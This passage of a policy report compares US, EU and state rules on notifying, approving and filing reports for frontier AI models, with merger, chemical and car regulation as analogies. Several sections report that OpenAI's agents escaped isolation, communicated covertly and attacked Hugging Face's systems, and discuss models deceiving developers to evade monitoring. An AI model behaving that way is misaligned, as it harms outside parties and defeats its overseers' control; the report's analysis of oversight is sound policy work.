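According to the same GAO report, the reviews had still led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals submitted since 1979, or about 11%, though nobody knows how many of the rest also deserved action.

Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA didn't respond to its notice in time. Congress then rewrote the law, turning a notice regime into an approval regime. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical, and the company can't start production until it does. If the information is insufficient, the EPA has to issue an order that limits the chemical or requires tests. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

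The EPA's reviews also became slow. Congress had solved the problem of missing data by giving the EPA work that it didn't have the staff to finish on time. In 2023, GAO found that the EPA had finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022, partly because of poor workforce planning.

Frontier developers test their products far more than chemical companies did. But a law that required only existing results would still favour a developer that avoided testing for dangers. Under merger law, the agency can issue a second request for missing information, which delays the merger until the companies supply it. An AI law could likewise let the regulator demand test results or access to the model, and delay deployment until the developer provides them.

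### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14409

The first American notice rule for frontier models was compulsory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order gave nobody the power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

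Trump set out his own scheme in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

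Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered. It could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The two could also work together to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the period as a preview before public release. If a developer planned a limited release on September 1 and a public launch on November 1, the government could get access from August 2, 91 days before the public. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. A developer that released a model straight to the public would have no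 date to count from, and the order doesn't address that case.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. The administration abandoned a May 2026 draft that would have allowed up to 90 days.

The test covers only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme. Executive Order 14110 was broader and also covered biological risks. But the new order offers access to the model itself, which is much more useful to a government with competent testers than the documents about models that the older order mainly produced.

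Under the section's last sentence, which people on both sides quote, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as their authority for a licensing rule. The sentence doesn't forbid licensing under another law, and the order's general provisions preserve every agency's existing legal powers. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

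### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

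Secrecy causes practical problems even if the framework is sensible. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't plan for rules it hasn't seen. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from developers, check the assessments. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist.

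Critics argue that the scheme is already a licensing system. Adam Conner makes this case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, drawing largely on what happened to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead launched a preview for a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. This happened within a month of the export controls on Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

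Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the process during those weeks as having no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis beyond government pressure. LawAI, a legal research institute, also calls the result a de facto licensing regime. It leaves open whether the order against Anthropic was wise and concludes that Congress needs to pass a law.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two unnamed people cited in the same article said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have early access.

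In the GPT-5.6 case, the critics seem to be right that advance notice worked as approval, because OpenAI changed its launch at officials' request and waited 12 days until they were satisfied. But this is one release, and without the text of the August framework, outsiders can't tell whether it made the arrangement permanent or replaced it with something looser.

*#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how voluntary participation could become compulsory in practice without any threats. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. The article also raises the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it. Whether a scheme that relies on pressure is compulsory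 in practice or irrelevant could well change with the administration, and perhaps vary by company.

### The European Union: an early notice and a late report

The EU's AI Act requires notice in two parts, the first of which comes early. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will.

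The second trigger matters more, because developers plan their training runs. The 100,000-chip run described earlier would pass 10^25 in just under three days, and its developer would know this before starting the run. The Commission could therefore hear about the model months before launch, when there is nothing to test yet and little to report except that the model is coming. The developer may attach arguments that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject them.

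The detailed account comes later, under the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 7 covers the Model Report, which describes the model, the risks the developer found, what it did about them and why it decided to go ahead. The developer has to write the report before placing the model on the EU market, but only has to give access by launch to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

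A developer may even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, or about three weeks, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it has to supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any important changes to the risks. So the AI Office might not read about the safety tests until about three weeks after the public gets the model.

The code's one other early deadline is for the safety framework, the document that explains how a developer will assess and reduce risks across its models. The developer has to finalize it within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before launch, then give the AI Office access within five business days. The office can learn from the framework how the developer intends to decide about a release, but not what the tests of the new model found.

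Neither the Act nor the code makes the developer wait for an answer. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, known as the digital omnibus, would mainly postpone duties for high-risk systems and would not change the two-week deadline in Article 52.

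Requiring the Model Report 30 days before launch would be a small change, but it would bring the EU's rules much closer to merger law. The AI Office would keep the early warning it already gets and would also have a month to review the evidence before launch. European users could wait up to a month longer for a model, unless developers finished the report while preparing the launch.

### Anthropic's draft bill

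Anthropic turned its June 2026 proposals into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Quartz (2026) reported that the June version would have let the government "block or delay" dangerous deployments. The draft bill gives the government much less power than that wording suggested.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to pass the same threshold as in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and prove its case there.

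Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators that register with the department and check the developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

The draft resembles merger law in making the government persuade a judge, but the differences mostly favour the developer.

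The FTC doesn't have to show that harm is imminent, because the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", which is a test of probability. Since *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), courts have also presumed that a merger is illegal if it concentrates a market too much, unless the companies can show otherwise. An AI law could include a similar presumption. For example, if expert testers got past a model's safeguards against help with biological weapons, the developer would have to show why the release was still safe.

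When the FTC asks for a preliminary injunction, the judge considers the agency's chance of winning and the public interest, and generally gives the companies' private losses less weight. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

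Merger law also gives the agencies time. Companies may not complete a large merger during the waiting period, so the FTC can read the filing, demand more documents and prepare for court before the deal closes. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft describe no equivalent waiting period. If an evaluator reported a danger the day before launch, the developer might release the model before the department finished writing its petition.

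Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Courts could act quickly in an emergency, as they do for urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Cimino accepted that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power.

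The worry about abuse is reasonable. Besides imposing the export controls, the Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary in scale, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. The government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. Even the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. Acting before the court rules seems the better design, particularly for open weights, since a few days of delay could make the ruling pointless. The difference is smaller for a hosted model, although an attacker could do a lot of damage in a week.

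Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim's other objection is that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

According to Stanciuc, the draft might even reduce the government's current powers, because it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said in a statement that the draft wouldn't replace other national security powers or export controls, which is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language on state laws, which it admits was "not precise enough".

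### The FRONTIER Act

Critics of Anthropic's draft usually compare it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and referred to committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the training of any earlier model the developer built on. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

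The duties grow with the size of the developer. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, gives these deadlines:

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | Developers of frontier models | Before or when deploying it |
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after qualifying |
| Independent audit | Large developers | Every year |
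| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | At least every six months |

A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies qualify.

The words "before or when" allow a developer to publish the model report on launch day, so it counts here as a post-launch filing. An earlier discussion draft also allowed launch-day publication. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office puts the deadline "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

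The six-monthly assessments could give the government earlier news, but only by luck. If a very large developer finishes a model two months before launch, and verifiers make their assessments exactly six months apart, the chance that an assessment falls within those two months is one in three. The report to the Commerce Department is due within 30 days. If the verifier takes the full 30 days, the chance that the report arrives before launch is one in six.

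The bill does include a strong emergency power. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The bill text defines this as a "present or impending" risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. PRIA reports that such an order could lapse after about 45 days, and that a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

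Under this design, the government acts first and the dispute goes to a judge afterwards, which reverses the order in Anthropic's draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* supports the design because specialists would do most of the checking and the department would intervene only in an emergency.

Executive Order 14409 can give the government access to a model before anyone else outside the company, but it gives the government no power over the release. The bill grants that power but doesn't ensure that the government sees the model in time to exercise it. A law that combined 30 days of compulsory access with section 8 would closely resemble merger notification, with an even stronger remedy.

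| Scheme | When the government learns | Compulsory wait | How it can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US mergers | Before the merger | Usually 30 days, longer after a second request | Court injunction |
| New US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days before production | 90 days, up to 180 | EPA order or court action |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before limited release, if the developer agrees | None | No power in the order |
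| EU AI Act and code | When the developer expects to pass 10^25 operations; full report at launch or up to 15 business days later | None | Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Within 72 hours of an evaluator finding imminent risk | None described | Court order |
| FRONTIER Act | At launch, or earlier through a verifier | None | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |

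### How much of the benefit notice keeps

The earlier example of a regulator deciding how long to test a model can also be used to compare approval with notice. As before, 8% of models are harmful and would cost $900 million each, a month of testing catches half of them, and delaying a harmless one by a month costs $5 million.

Three months of testing catch seven-eighths of harmful models, which averts 0.08 × $900 million × 7/8 = $63 million in expected harm. The wait costs 0.92 × $5 million × 3 = $13.8 million. Now suppose that advance notice has a fixed three-month wait, and that the authority can stop only nine in ten of the models it objects to, because judges sometimes disagree with it. The table also includes a case in which the office is overloaded and can examine only half the models on time. The other half wait three more months under approval, but go on sale unexamined under notice.

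| Regime | Harm averted | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all reviews on time | 63.0 | 13.8 | 49.2 |
| Notice, all reviews on time | 56.7 | 13.8 | 42.9 |
| Approval, half the reviews late | 63.0 | 20.7 | 42.3 |
| Notice, half the models unexamined | 28.4 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Notice, no way to stop a release | 0 | 13.8 | −13.8 |

Notice keeps 87% of the net benefit of approval with a capable office and about a third with the overloaded one. Supporters like notice because it prevents a slow authority from holding up harmless models, but it also prevents the authority from holding up harmful ones. In this example the second effect is much larger, because a harmful model does so much more damage than a few months' delay. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that reviewers would rarely spot it, would get a different answer and might well conclude that neither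 regime justifies the delay.

The example also slightly understates the value of notice. An authority that finds a flaw may not need to stop the deployment, because the developer may fix the flaw when told. Merger agencies get many of their results this way, when companies change a deal or drop it before trial. The wait also delays the developer less if it overlaps with work the developer would do anyway, such as its own tests or a limited release. This is equally true under an approval regime, so it is a reason to file early under either one.

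The length of access also matters. If the government could act on what it found, the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would avert at most 36 in this example, compared with 63 for the 90 days in the May draft. The extra two months would add 9.2 to the losses from delay, so the longer period would be better by 17.8.

So notice gives most of the benefit of approval with less burden only where the authority can examine the model before launch and act on what it finds. None of the AI schemes described here clearly meets both conditions. The FRONTIER Act comes closest on the power to act, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists many jobs for the official in charge, including writing rules for safety frameworks, licensing the verifiers, defining a "substantial modification" and reading every incident report. The June discussion draft had authorised $100 million a year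 for 2027 to 2029 and special pay for technical experts at CAISI. The EPA's record after 2016 suggests what can happen when an agency is given new duties without the staff to carry them out.

Early access has one benefit even if the government cannot stop a release. Executive Order 14409 also set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If they had a month to use a model that is very good at finding such flaws, they could fix some of the worst before attackers could use it too. Warning is less useful against other dangers. Software companies can send out a patch in days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen would take months even with an early start.

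## Filing at or after launch

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which the developer of a frontier model judges its own product and must file documents at launch or after something has gone wrong. American car regulation is similar in that no authority approves the safety of a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, sells it, and has to report and repair any dangerous defect it finds later.

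### How cars reach the market

Congress created the American system of vehicle safety regulation in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, and each manufacturer puts a label on its vehicles to certify that they comply. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and tests them, but it doesn't examine a new car model before launch. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must then notify the owners and repair the cars for free. Under a law from 2000, manufacturers also file quarterly data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, which can reveal defects that a company has missed or hasn't admitted.

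The European Union uses type approval for vehicles. A national authority has to approve each new type, usually after tests on representative cars, before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, a new car similarly needs an EPA certificate for exhaust emissions before sale.

Road deaths can't show which system is better, because Americans and Europeans drive different distances on different roads. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2018) gives a better comparison by estimating how well cars protect people in similar crashes. For a typical set of American front and side crashes, it estimates the risk of serious or fatal injury at 2.3% in cars built to European standards and 3.5% in cars built to American ones. In rollovers, the risk is 12.8% in the European cars and 7.1% in the American ones. These estimates are uncertain, and the differences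 probably have more to do with what each set of standards requires than with who checks the cars, so they don't show whether approval or self-certification produces safer vehicles.

In the best-known failure of the American system, a company didn't report a defect and the regulator didn't act on the signs of it. Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers had seen the fault before the first of these cars went on sale in the early 2000s, but the company didn't begin a recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times, despite having a state trooper's report that linked the switch to airbags that failed to open. It later fined GM $35 million,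 the legal maximum at the time. Approval before sale might also have missed the fault, because the switch fell short of GM's own specification, which a government test probably wouldn't have checked.

### What California requires at launch

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer can therefore post the report at launch, which gives the public no time to read it first. No state official has to read it either, because the developer only has to post it on its own website.

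A staged release gives more warning because SB 53 counts a limited release as deployment, so the report is due before the public launch. The exception is a release to a partner whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the gap between the limited release and the public launch was about 12 days.

The contents depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer has to give:

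- its website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

None of these items describes a safety test. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under their safety frameworks. A start-up that had raised billions but had little revenue could release a frontier model without publishing any test results.

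SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. This gives the developer a reason to promise little, and the law sets no minimum standard of safety. A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently loosen the framework and release a model under the looser terms before explaining the change.

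Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to send it to the state.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its duties faces no penalty under the statute.

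### Whether the bill once required earlier publication

SB 53's transparency rules seem to have allowed publication on the day of deployment from the start. Senator Scott Wiener added those rules in July 2025, and an analysis of the July 8 version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), already uses the phrase "before or concurrently with". Some summaries give the impression that publication must come before deployment, including one official analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which shortens the duty to "before deploying".

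Two other bills did set conditions before release, which may have added to the confusion. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training and a risk assessment before deployment, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that required developers to publish a safety protocol before deployment and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A later amendment replaced that version.

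California did weaken SB 53 in other ways. The July version would have required developers to explain why they were deploying a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and to disclose how much time outside testers had with it. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists further cuts made to answer opponents, including the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Legislators dropped a proposal for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

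### When an incident has to be reported

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

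The July version of the bill covered any unauthorised access to the weights. Under the law as passed, if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the theft would not trigger a report. This is a serious gap, because the state would most need to know about the theft before the thief used the model.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might also have fallen outside the definition. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, but no deaths or injuries are known, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes agents that should have stayed isolated but found a way to communicate. A lawyer could argue that they used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, which would fit the fourth category, but this isn't obvious.

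### New York and Illinois

Two more states have copied most of SB 53. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The table compares California's law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

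| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | On the developer's website, before or at deployment | Same | Same, with large developers' risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
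| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Suitable authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Statement identifying a large developer | None | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model; renewed every two years | Same; renewed every year |
| Independent audit of a large developer | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
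| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

New York's 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's 15 days. It also starts earlier, because the time can run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it hasn't finished investigating. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) confirms the limit and the 2027 start.

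Large developers must file a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois before deployment, because they can't lawfully operate a frontier model in either state without one. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, with no information about any model. Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which may help the states hire staff.

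Illinois sets no separate start date for reports on new models or for incident reports. Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January, so these duties would begin in January 2027. But a large developer's report on a new model must summarise assessments made under its framework, which isn't due until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the reports alongside the duties that begin in 2028, and it also gives the deadline only as "before deploying".

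The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and a developer can't make their pay depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could still find that a developer with a weak framework had fully complied.

### Europe's incident deadlines

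The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer a set number of days to file its first report after learning that its model was involved in a harm, and the number depends on the kind of harm.

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
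| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

It may seem odd that a death allows more time than a theft. One likely reason is that a quick warning can still limit the damage from a stolen model or a failing power grid. The developer then has to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks, and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code therefore covers the stolen weights that SB 53 leaves out. (The developer's Model Report is a separate duty.)

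The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also notes that a company can't always reconstruct an incident, because the records may be scattered or overwritten. It says developers need ways to track this information before anything goes wrong. The American state laws require large developers to describe how they identify and respond to incidents, but let each company choose its method.

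### Late model documentation in 2025

Before SB 53, publishing a system card or model card was voluntary in the United States, and developers released several well-known models in 2025 without one.

| Release | First available | Safety document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, a research agent | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Short model card in mid-April | About 3 weeks |
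| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No separate system card | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

Google said that its March release was experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models, but the promise let them decide which releases counted as significant.

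Google's excuse would not work under SB 53, since letting outsiders use an experimental model is still deployment. OpenAI's excuse could still work for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model was below that threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

Nobody has traced serious harm to these delays. But outside researchers had no official safety results to examine while many people began using the models. Three weeks is also a long time when a model may have a successor within months.

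### The first year under SB 53

Most of the law's duties have applied throughout 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex that February without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are a predictable problem when a law enforces companies' own policies without setting a standard.

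Companies' incident reporting is much harder to judge because the reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

California's most prominent action against a developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued on November 16. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part. But SB 53 on its own provides only for modest fines, and Bonta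 is also seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. No court has ruled on that accusation yet. If it's true, a duty to file reports is of limited use without strong powers to investigate the companies that file them.

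### Why filing might be enough

Filing at or after launch avoids delay and draws on evidence from real use. It also requires fewer government experts, because the state can concentrate on the models that cause problems instead of examining every one.

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 gave another reason, which the committee's September analysis repeats. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid the evidence. AI developers likewise know the most about the risks of their own models, and compulsory reports make it harder to keep that knowledge from the public. The group wanted to require developers to report incidents and to allow users to report them, and SB 53 lets members of the public do so.

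*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what they say. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma if the checking happens, but SB 53 gives the state little help with checking because it includes no audit and no right to test a model. According to the report, the law is not sufficient, and California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them.

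Filing can be better than a review in the earlier example, where 8% of models are harmful, each harmful model does $900 million of damage if released, and a three-month review has a net benefit of $49.2 million per model. If the damage builds up evenly over a year, at $75 million a month, and a filing rule leads the developer to find, report and repair the fault within two months of launch, the damage is $150 million instead of $900 million. The rule then averts 0.08 × $750 million = $60 million in expected harm per model, without delaying harmless models.

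The table gives the net benefit in millions of dollars. In the last column, all the damage happens at once, before anyone can respond.

| Regime | Damage builds up over a year | Damage happens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Filing alone | 60.0 | 0 |
| Three-month review alone | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Three-month review, then filing | 56.7 | 49.2 |

The review misses one harmful model in eight, which leaves $9 million of expected harm. Filing prevents five-sixths of that, or $7.5 million, if the damage is gradual.

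Filing alone does best when damage is gradual, but only by $3.3 million. If a share *s* of harmful models do their damage suddenly, filing alone is worth $60(1 − *s*) million, and the review followed by filing is worth $49.2 + 7.5(1 − *s*) million. These are equal when *s* is about 0.06, so in this example the review is worth adding if more than about one in 16 harmful models does its damage suddenly. The example overstates the value of filing, because many developers would repair a serious fault without a legal duty to report it.

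### Why it might not be

The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers find and report faults within two months. If they do so for only half of the harmful models, the benefit of filing in the gradual case falls to $30 million, well below the benefit of the review.

Developers may not notice an incident at all. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer discovers the problem or has good reason to suspect it, so a company with poor monitoring may owe fewer reports than a careful one.

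A company that notices an incident may leave the worst part out of its report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Investigators could establish what had happened because there was an injured victim and a video, but an incident inside an AI developer's own computers may leave neither.

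SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by protecting employees who report dangers, but it covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The July version of the bill would have covered other employees and contractors.

A report is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. The Office of Emergency Services has to review every incident report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a repair. It may pass the report to other agencies after considering the risks to secrecy. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, so that a warning filed in New York could reach officials elsewhere. Sharing would help only with the reports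 that developers file, and none of the three state laws requires them to report the theft of a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

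## What developers and regulators cannot see at launch

If a developer files notice earlier, the regulator learns sooner what the developer already knows about a new model. Changing the filing date doesn't help with facts that nobody knows yet, because someone has to run a new test or wait until people use the model to learn them.

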